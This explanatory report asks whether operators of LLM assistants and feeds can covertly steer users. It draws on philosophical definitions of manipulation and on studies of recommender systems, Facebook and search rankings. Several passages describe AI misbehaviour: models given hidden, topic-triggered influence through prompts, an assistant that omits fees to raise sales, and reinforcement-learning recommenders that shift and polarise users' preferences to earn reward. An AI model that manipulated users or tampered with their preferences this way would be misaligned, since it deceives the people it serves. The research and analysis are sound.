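# Can an LLM Intermediary Run by Someone Else Manipulate Its Users?

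## What an LLM intermediary is and who controls it

An LLM intermediary is a large language model that stands between a person and something the person wants to reach, such as information, other people or a seller. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT when it answers a question and the button on a social network that offers to improve a post. A company usually runs the model and can change how it behaves at any time. The company could use this position to steer users, which means moving what they believe or choose in a direction that someone else has set. Steering can be fair, as when an assistant lays out good evidence for a vaccine. This is rational persuasion, because the user can examine the reasons and reject them. Manipulation instead bypasses a person's reasoning, usually covertly, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

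A person asks an assistant whether their country should raise the minimum wage. It answers that some workers would earn more, some small firms might hire less, economists disagree, and a moderate rise is probably safe. The person cannot see whether the company behind the assistant gave it instructions about economic policy, which studies the software retrieved or passed over, or whether it left out any arguments. The answer may be perfectly fair, but an unfair answer could look the same to them.

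### How an answer comes about

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Programmers don't write rules for what it says about a topic such as the minimum wage. Any leaning in its answer comes from the weights or from the text it is given, and companies influence both.

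The company that builds a model trains it by adjusting its weights to better predict a large body of text, so the weights partly reflect opinions that are common in that text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked models from five families for statements on contested topics such as abortion and feminism. The opinions were largely similar across families, perhaps because the developers had trained on much the same internet text.

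After this main stage of training, a model will continue any text. Fine-tuning is further training that changes its habits and leanings. OpenAI explained in a 2024 text, reprinted in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, that it fine-tunes its models on conversations in which they play only the assistant. Companies also fine-tune on human ratings, making the kinds of answer that raters preferred more likely. If raters preferred cautious answers on economics, a person who asks about wages is more likely to get a cautious answer. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) write in *Unknown Unknowns* that, as a side effect, such methods can make models too persuasive in defence of wrong claims or lead them to mirror the user's beliefs.

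The model's input is easier to change than the model itself, because no retraining is necessary. The user typed one sentence, but the input is much longer. It normally opens with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company running the service writes and the user usually never sees. Adding one line there, such as an instruction to stress the risks of wage rises, could affect every later conversation on the subject. The software may also run a search and paste passages from the results into the input. If it fetches three studies that found job losses and none that found the opposite, the model can summarise them faithfully and still mislead the user.

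ChatGPT's memory can also draw on past chats, saved details, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through earlier conversations and keeps an updated picture of the user. OpenAI published pairs of answers to show the difference memory makes. In one pair, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist that mentions several makers. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and lights, and recommends one flash trigger by its product number.

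That trigger carries the brand of a retailer, Backscatter, which has a commercial interest in selling it. Much of the retrieved evidence comes from Backscatter's own web pages, including the statement that a rival converter gives only manual or high-speed flash with Backscatter's lights. The stored profile also narrowed the question to one person's equipment. The advice may well be right, and the user can follow the links to check it.

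ChatGPT users can see some of what shapes a personalised answer. A list of sources may appear under the answer, and users can read a summary of what the assistant remembers. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response, and that the summary can omit details. Two neighbours who ask the same question about wages can therefore get different answers and be unable to work out why.

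The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question asked twice gives two different texts. A single lopsided answer is therefore little evidence of directional bias, which is a tilt towards one side that recurs across many outputs. Detecting it takes a large sample, and an ordinary user sees only their own conversations.

### Developer, operator, sponsor and user

The developer trains the model. The operator runs it and sets its instructions, and the user is the person who interacts with it. A sponsor pays for output that favours it, as a shop might pay to be recommended. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, while an airline that uses an OpenAI model on its help page is only an operator.

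OpenAI confusingly calls the operator, here the airline, the "developer". In February 2025 it said its models should rank the platform's instructions (OpenAI's own) first, then the developer's, then the user's, so the operator outranks the user. The rule goes back to the first edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. The example there is an operator that sets the model up as a maths tutor and restricts what it may tell the student. The rule is sensible for a tutor, and most other products built on a language model also wouldn't work if any user could cancel the operator's instructions.

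The same rule leaves room for steering. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) has the model obey users and operators except in set categories that call for refusal or a safer reply. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which neither operators nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority itself. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI reasons that an explicit instruction keeps any shift in factual stance "transparent and legible". That works when the user gives the instruction, but when an operator writes it into a system prompt, the shift is legible only to the operator.

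OpenAI has promised more for its own products. It says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, and that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. These public promises are worth having because breaking them would be embarrassing. But the pledge about system messages covers only services that OpenAI runs itself, and the airline has made no such pledge to its customers. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

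An operator does not need the developer's help either. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (weights) are public. Srivastav and colleagues produced ten kinds of covert influence in two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, without changing the weights. They used only prompts, routing and simple rules for editing the output. The models answered normally unless a conversation touched a chosen topic or context. The researchers deliberately made the influence overt to give detection methods an easy test, so the experiment is evidence that the set-up takes little effort, but not of how well the influence would work on people.

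Money from sponsors can create a hidden incentive, a goal the model pursues for the operator or a sponsor without the user knowing. OpenAI has already piloted advertising and reported that the pilot reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the company's plan for AI in search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization", as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. A clearly labelled advertisement is not a hidden incentive, but payment creates one when it affects the answer itself and nobody tells the user.

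This report focuses on the operator, but outsiders can also bias a model, for instance by planting material in its training data. Srivastav and colleagues list this under data poisoning.

### The jobs an intermediary does

Answering questions is the most familiar job of an LLM intermediary, and both chatbots and search engines now do it. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of a single search experience across AI Overviews, Google's written summaries on the results page, and AI Mode, its conversational search. Readers of an old results page could see even the tenth link, but a written answer merges its sources into one text and doesn't show which pages the software read and left out.

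Summaries have a similar weakness. YouTube has generated summaries of videos from their transcripts, and the social network X offers AI-written context for other people's posts. Someone who reads the summary instead of watching the video gives up the easiest way to notice what the summary left out. Unusually, X has published how its feature works, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace a tilt on abortion to one guideline in the feature's instructions. Someone reading only the AI-written context would probably not have found it.

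When an LLM rewrites a user's post, the user sees both versions and agrees to the change, but cannot see whether the tool pushes everyone else's posts the same way. Readers see only the rewritten version. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who drafts a mild post saying that AI might be useful for tailoring education to students. An "improve" button turns it into a rousing call to embrace AI for every student, and the user publishes the new version because they find it more engaging. LinkedIn offered a tool of this kind for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026.

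When an LLM intermediary recommends something, the user doesn't see the alternatives or the reason for the choice. Srivastav and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing a sponsorship. They also describe systems that guess how much a user is willing to pay, then stress convenience and play down price. Each suggestion on its own can look like ordinary help.

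Agents go further than other intermediaries because they act for the user. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are assistants that run around the clock with their own cloud computer and browser, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch. In the account's example, a rival releases a competing product after working hours, the user phones the agent, and by the next morning the agent has reworked the launch plan. Google plans to bring agents that make bookings and purchases into search. A user who hands over a purchase sees the result and perhaps a short explanation, but not the offers the agent rejected. An operator could therefore change what people buy without persuading them, and there may be no persuasive text for the user to read.

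### How many people use one

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) also reported the billion figure. The two totals cannot be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and because many people use both companies' services.

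Far fewer people use agents. OpenAI says more than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex, about 3 per cent of its weekly total (三易生活, *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿*, 2026). This figure is only a rough guide to the use of personal agents, since people use Codex to write software, not to do their shopping.

Americans' use of AI assistants is concentrated in two companies' products. Rijo cites estimates by Comscore, an audience-measurement firm, that ChatGPT received 50 per cent of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30 per cent. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, but even if the shares are somewhat off, OpenAI and Google control the settings for most of those prompts. They can also change which models people can use. On 9 October, Google withdrew two of the three Gemini models from free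 accounts and gave no reason in its help pages.

These counts miss people who use a language model inside another company's product, often without knowing whose model it is. Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its programming interfaces, which outside companies use to build the models into their own software. That was more than four times the rate a year earlier. The figure measures traffic rather than people, but much of that traffic must pass through operators that few users could name.

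### Three separate questions

Whether an operator could manipulate people on this scale depends on three things that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the wording of an answer can influence people at all. Researchers can test this by giving slanted text to some participants and neutral text to others, then comparing what they think or choose afterwards.

Another question is whether the intermediary changes users' opinions without their noticing. A shift in opinion is not enough to show this, because a person who argues with an openly partisan chatbot may change their mind knowing full well what the chatbot is for. Researchers also have to find out what participants noticed in the text and whether they recognised its slant.

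The last question is whether users can check. A user may suspect that the assistant's answer on the minimum wage is tilted but be unable to confirm it. The most they can do is a small black-box audit, which means asking questions and studying the answers without access to the instructions, weights or logs. Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. A tilt might be undetectable but too weak to matter, or strong but obvious to anyone who asked the same question a few dozen times.

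## How manipulation differs from persuasion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, as a robber with a gun does, and the victim understands what is happening. Philosophers agree on little beyond these contrasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and it raises objections to all three.

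The choice of definition matters for LLM intermediaries because the same answer can be manipulation on one definition and not on another. Suppose a bank runs an assistant, and a customer with £100,000 of retirement savings asks it about a pension fund that the bank sells. The fund charges fees of 1.5 per cent a year, while a plain alternative charges 0.3 per cent. If both earn 5 per cent a year before fees, after 30 years the customer would have about £281,000 in the bank's fund or £397,000 in the cheaper one. The assistant might recommend the bank's fund in any of these ways:

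- (a) It says that the bank sells the fund, states the fees, and argues that the managers' record justifies them.
- (b) It says only true things about the fund's size, past returns and convenient app, and leaves out the fees.
- (c) The customer has mentioned a fear of growing old in poverty. The assistant dwells on that fear and warns that every month of delay makes poverty more likely.
- (d) Nobody at the bank wants the assistant to favour the fund, or knows that it does. Its training text happened to contain a lot of praise for the fund, so it keeps recommending it and seldom brings up the fees.

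### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is unaware of and could not easily discover by trying to work out what had affected their decision. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in how people decide, such as anxiety or a tendency to fix on the first number they see. Manipulation doesn't require this, but a manipulator who knows a particular person's weaknesses is likely to be more effective. The influence must, however, be hidden deliberately, since people expect chance and circumstance to affect their decisions in ways they don't notice, but don't expect someone to be meddling.

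The open argument for the fund is plainly not manipulation on this account. The missing fees are a harder case. The customer can read every word of the answer and knows that it recommends a fund, so it is unclear exactly what is hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is too difficult to define. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets frighten people through psychological mechanisms that no government explains on the packet, yet few would call the warnings manipulative.

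The best reply is that people can decide competently without knowing everything, as long as their ordinary assumptions hold. A smoker correctly assumes that health officials put the picture there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence hidden. Someone who asks about a pension assumes that the answer would mention a large fee. The bank exploits that assumption when it leaves out the fees, so the omission is hidden influence even though every sentence in the answer is true.

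Whether the appeal to fear is manipulation depends on whether the customer recognises the tactic. A customer who recognises it and gives in anyway has either acted on a bad reason or, if the pressure was irresistible, been coerced. The bias from training is not manipulation, because nobody meant to hide anything.

### Leading someone astray

An older account, Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), does not require manipulation to be hidden. It compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with a proper setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant to the matter at hand, their desires should follow what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings. Noggle defines the settings by the influencer's own view of what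 is true, relevant and appropriate, just as lying is defined by what the speaker disbelieves, even if it turns out to be true.

Noggle gives an example much like the missing fees, in which a charity collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that much of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for its fundraisers. He counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation, so the bank manipulates if it thinks the fees matter and leaves them out to keep the customer from considering them. A bank that sincerely thought the fees trivial would be giving bad advice, but not manipulating. Noggle accepts such results, holding that even a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating, though he may be doing something worse.

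He also describes a man who reminds his partner of possible lay-offs at her firm so that her anxiety will make her give way in an argument about whose family to visit for the holidays. Her worry may be justified, but it has no bearing on the visit. Fear of poverty does bear on a pension, so the appeal to fear is less clear-cut. It is manipulation if the bank believes that the customer has no reason to be so frightened, or if it knows that the fear is a reason to save but not to choose this fund. It can be manipulation even if the customer sees through the tactic, since people can know that someone is playing on their emotions and still give in. The tilt from training again falls outside the definition, because nobody is trying to lead the customer astray.

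Nagging and peer pressure are hard for this account to explain because they seem manipulative, yet the victim need not end up with a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle extended his theory in a 2025 book to cover people who give in to pressure against their own better judgement, which he treats as another kind of mistake. In a rival 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever define manipulation, and that cases only resemble clear examples of it to a greater or lesser degree. On Cohen's view, the missing fees could well be a borderline case.

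### Careless influence

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a woman cancels a trip to New York because her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The guilt trip can be obvious and still work. In Klenk's own example, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt whether she should remain childless.

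Those who define manipulation as hidden influence can simply deny that these are cases of manipulation. Klenk's stronger argument is that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating once the buyer sees through him, even though he is doing nothing different. Victims would also seem to have a duty to notice manipulation, and governments would be tempted to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Education would do little about the missing fees, because nothing in the assistant's answer reveals the omission. Defenders of the definition can account for the salesman by condemning practices that would be expected to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed in a given case, but this doesn't account for the advertising expert.

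Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons they may have for doing so. Even if the fund suits the customer perfectly, the bank manipulates them if it would have used the same pitch regardless of whether it helped them see why the fund is right for them. On this account, leaving out the fees and appealing to fear are both likely to be manipulation, whether or not the customer notices.

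Oddly, Klenk's definition can count even an open argument as manipulation. Suppose the bank tests a hundred pitches and keeps the one that brings in the most money, which happens to be the honest one. Every sentence in it gives the customer a good reason, but the bank would have used a frightening pitch just as readily if it had earned more, so the honest pitch is manipulative by Klenk's definition. He accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling will also count, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. His reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less useful to a customer who wants to complain.

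### Definitions made for AI

These accounts all start from human manipulators. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system might manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. They describe four features that a definition could use, which they call axes, and explain the problems with each, but don't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have improved its score during training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and checking for a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the score. Such a path exists if a developer rewards a model whenever users sound convinced. But training may never lead the model to exploit it, and a model can also manipulate without any incentive, for instance by copying sales talk from its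 training text, which is roughly how the tilt towards the pension fund came about.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an influence if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. This definition does not assume that the system has a mind. A definition of manipulation without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system produces once while trying random actions. However, a definition that includes intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

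Covertness, the third axis, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to specify what they must be unaware of. Few customers know how a language model produces an answer, so on a loose reading everything it writes is covert. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

The last axis is harm, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a pension, one could compare the final balances, but any judgement about whether a change in political opinion leaves a person worse off is itself political.

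*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them then at Google DeepMind, avoids some of these problems by judging the text that a model produces. Under its definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. A rationally persuasive output relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition mentions anyone's intentions, although Susser is a co-author. The same words would therefore be classified the same way whether the assistant produced them on the bank's instructions, as in case (b), or by accident, as in case (d).

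El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they end up choosing. Outcome harm is the damage that results from the choice. A customer who invests in a fund because of an honest argument may lose half their savings in a crash, which is outcome harm without process harm. If the assistant frightens the customer into investing and the fund does well, the customer suffers only process harm. The researchers concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. For instance, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

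They rank fearmongering and deception among the tactics most likely to cause process harm, and give selective omission, which they call cherry-picking, an intermediate risk. They admit that the ranking is "not an exact science", and it looks wrong for the pension. The customer has at least some chance of recognising an appeal to fear, but has no warning about the missing fees, which could cost £116,000.

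Here is how each account would probably classify the bank's four cases as manipulation or not:

| Account | (a) Open argument | (b) Missing fees | (c) Appeal to fear | (d) Tilt from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes, if the bank meant to hide them and succeeded | Only if the customer misses the tactic | No |
| Noggle | No, if the bank believes the argument | Yes, if the bank thinks the fees matter | Yes, if the bank thinks the fear excessive or irrelevant | No |
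| Klenk | No, if the bank chose it to show the customer reasons | Yes, if the bank didn't care about showing reasons | Yes, on the same condition | Not by the bank, while it is unaware |
| Carroll and colleagues | No, because it is not covert | Probably, if the omission is systematic and serves a goal | Only if it is covert | Unclear: covert and perhaps harmful, but unplanned |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | Yes, if the omission misrepresents the fund | Yes, if it exaggerates the danger | Yes, if the omission misrepresents the fund |

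The disagreement about the missing fees is mostly about what the bank must have known or wanted. The tilt raises a more basic disagreement about whether manipulation requires a manipulator.

### Whose intention counts

A language model might count as a manipulator even if it has no inner life. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, by their co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An assistant that never learns whether the customer bought the fund does not meet the second condition. An agent that opens the account itself and works towards a sales target could meet all four.

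Another test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A tester could tell the pension assistant that this customer is not eligible for the fund. If the assistant then mentions the fees, the earlier omission looks like part of a plan to sell. A model that left out the fees only because of a bias from training would probably still omit them.

Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because something that cannot understand what a reason is can hardly aim to reveal one. His premise was that most AI systems could not even understand causality. That premise is much weaker now that assistants can explain why a high fee matters over 30 years and answer a customer's objections. It is still unclear whether a given assistant would rely only on good reasons if other wording sold more.

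In many cases the operator's intention is enough for manipulation, whether or not the model has intentions of its own. If the bank uses its system prompt to instruct the assistant to leave out the fees, the bank is the manipulator and the model is its tool, much like a misleading brochure.

The case is harder if the bank only tells the assistant to increase sales, or trains it on sales figures, and the assistant arrives at the omission by itself. On Noggle's account there may then be no manipulator, because the bank did not try to mislead anyone and the model may have no beliefs of its own to contradict. This is a serious gap, since a company could escape the charge simply by not looking at how its assistant gets results. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, would close it by requiring only that manipulators pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. Klenk's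 carelessness standard would also close it. For operators who tune a model to sell, either standard is better than one that requires a deliberate plan to deceive.

The same reasoning applies to the tilt from training once somebody reports it. Before that, the bank is not using the tilt for any purpose. If the bank reads the report and keeps the tilt because it is profitable, it has started to use the assistant carelessly in Klenk's sense, even though the assistant's answers have not changed.

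All of this is difficult to prove. Noggle concedes that even between two people, proving it takes detailed knowledge of what the influencer believed and thought appropriate, and a bank's customers can't read its system prompt or its emails. A definition based on outputs is more practical for them, as long as someone knows about the fees and checks a large enough sample of answers. A draft of the EU's AI Act that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also covers techniques that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect. It makes sense to look at outputs when detecting manipulation, and at what the operator knew and wanted when deciding how much to blame the operator.

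### Influence that benefits the user

Now suppose the bank comes to believe that the cheap fund is better for everyone, and secretly instructs the assistant to steer customers towards it by leaving out anything that might put them off. A typical customer ends up £116,000 richer. If manipulation is hidden influence, this is still manipulation, because the customer decides without knowing that the bank has filtered the information.

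Noggle is more lenient about some kinds of helpful influence. He does not think it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counselling" because it corrects the listener's response through their feelings. An assistant could therefore make a customer who has saved nothing as afraid as their situation warrants without manipulating them. It would still be manipulating the customer if it left out drawbacks that the bank considers relevant, even if the motive was kind.

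Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A common view is that there is usually some moral reason against manipulation, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may well be right to do it, but it would have been better to find an honest way.

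*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and autonomy, and because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. The second reason is especially strong when an operator writes one instruction for all its customers. The bank doesn't know which of them ought to pay off an expensive debt first, or which are too ill to expect a long retirement. If the assistant gave its reasons openly, those customers could see that the advice didn't fit them.

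People can also ask to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone might want a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics, and that teaching software would be useless if it never changed what students believe. A customer could ask the assistant to nag them about saving every payday. They would have agreed to the nagging, but not to the assistant using it to sell them the bank's own fund.

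## What ranking feeds showed about operators steering users

Companies could steer people with software long before language models could write well. Social networks choose which posts each user sees first, and search engines do the same with web pages. Researchers have tested such choices on real users since at least 2010, once on 61 million people in a single day. This evidence is older and larger in scale than the evidence on LLM intermediaries.

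### How a feed works

A feed is the stream of posts that appears when someone opens a social network. Early feeds simply listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most feeds now use a recommender system, which is software that picks and orders items for each person. It works in a loop:

1. The software collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and often from strangers.
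2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, like it, comment on it or keep watching it. Companies call all of this engagement.
3. The software combines the predictions into a score, using weights that the company chooses, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.
4. The user sees the top posts and may never reach the rest.
5. The software records what the user does, and the company trains the model on those records. The next predictions therefore depend partly on what the last ranking showed.

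Suppose a company counts a like as 1 point and a comment as 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.3. An angry political post has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.65 and goes first. If the company cuts the value of a comment to 2 points, the photo scores 0.22 and the political post 0.17, so the photo goes first. By changing one number, the company has reordered everyone's feed, whether or not anyone there has a view about politics.

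*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that sensational, moralising and hostile posts attract more engagement. A company that ranks by engagement will therefore tend to show more of them, whether or not it intends to.

### Why a system can gain by changing what people want

A recommender that looks only one click ahead does best by serving the tastes a user already has. Some companies instead train recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period, often with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that such a system can earn more reward by changing the user's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A taste may be easier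 to satisfy because there is more material for it, or because people who have it strongly click more.

Imagine a user who has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on any gardening post. Their chance of clicking on a post of political outrage starts at 30 per cent, but rises by 10 points each time they see one, up to a limit of 80 per cent. The expected number of clicks adds up like this:

| Posts shown so far | Gardening only | Political outrage only |
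|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A system that optimizes only for the next click would always show gardening. One that counts all ten clicks equally would show outrage from the start, losing some clicks on the first two posts but making the user more responsive later. The company can weaken this incentive by discounting later clicks. If each click counts half as much as the one before it, outrage is worth about 0.8 and gardening 1.0, so the system would show gardening.

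Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how much of a system's engagement depends on having changed the user. In the simplest version, they ask how many clicks the same posts would have earned if the user's tastes had stayed the same. The ten political posts would have earned 3 clicks, so the other 3.5 come from the change. But tastes also change on their own, so for a fairer comparison the researchers estimate how tastes would have developed if the software had picked posts at random.

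In tests on simulated users, a long-term recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The long-term system scored 35 per cent worse on the study's measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. Making a recommender short-sighted therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

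Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the same behaviour user tampering. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions that the system cannot observe therefore affect its reward, and the articles it shows can affect those opinions. To exploit this, the software only has to learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later, so it needs no representation of what an opinion is. In their simulation of political content, a standard learning algorithm consistently polarised users with its early recommendations, then showed them material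 that matched their new views.

Both groups of researchers built simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. Their results are good evidence that ordinary training can find and exploit such a weakness, but they don't show how strong it is in real people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides some support for the general worry. In its controlled experiment, rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material.

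### Facebook's early experiments

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of the feeds of about 60 million adult Americans. It encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

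People who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no effect. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect of the version with pictures could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. Bond and colleagues estimate that this version brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The second estimate is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect per friend across millions of friendships.

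This openly encouraged people to vote for whichever candidate they preferred, so few people would call it manipulation. But an operator could show the same message only to likely supporters of one party. Each of them would see an ordinary reminder, and nobody could tell from their own screen who hadn't received one. Even a much smaller effect might matter in a close race, since George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000.

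For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics covertly ran an emotional contagion study on 689,003 Facebook users. The journal PNAS published it in 2014. The software hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group, and some of those with negative words from another. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

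These effects are tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood. The study is better evidence that an operator can change a feed secretly, since users had no way to notice that posts were missing. Kramer and his colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Weeks later Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in the journal. He warned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out, and added that a private company like Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal research rule that sets out those principles.

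### Search rankings and undecided voters

Research on search engines has reported much larger effects. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave people a mock search engine with real web pages about election candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw those favouring one candidate at the top, while others saw those favouring the rival. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), they reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it. The five experiments had 4,556 participants in the United States and India, according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper in the same series.

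The headline figure of 48 per cent is misleading, as Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers*. In the first experiment, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they hardly knew. One group of 34 saw results favouring candidate A, whose supporters rose from 8 to 22. Another group of 34 saw results favouring candidate B, whose supporters rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains, 14 and 1, and divided by the 31 people who had supported the favoured candidate at the start, which gives 48 per cent. But a real search engine would favour only one candidate in an election, and in this experiment the gain depended almost entirely on which one.

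The most realistic experiment took place in India just before an election, with three candidates the participants knew. The favoured candidate gained 29 supporters out of 709 people in one group, 16 out of 688 in another and 32 out of 753 in the third, or 2 to 4 per cent of each group. By the original study's measure, the same data give a shift of 10.6 per cent, or almost 20 per cent if people who moved away from the favoured candidate are left out. The 80 per cent that Epstein has often quoted comes from a single demographic subgroup. Zweig still thinks the effect is real, and a shift of 2 to 4 per cent could decide many elections. But the experiment had no control group, so even this range is uncertain.

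In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) extended the method to artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality. They admitted only people without strong opinions on the topic, 1,137 in total. Among the 246 people who saw biased results about AI, the number choosing the favoured view rose from 124 to 155. The researchers report a 25 per cent increase, measured against the original 124, but the extra 31 people are 13 per cent of the group. That is still a large shift for one search session of up to 15 minutes.

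About 38 per cent of those 246 people noticed the bias, so an undisguised ranking is fairly easy to spot. Noticing the bias may not help much, though, since in one of the 2015 experiments only 8.6 per cent of participants recognised it, and they shifted further on average than everyone else.

### The Meta experiments and the dispute over them

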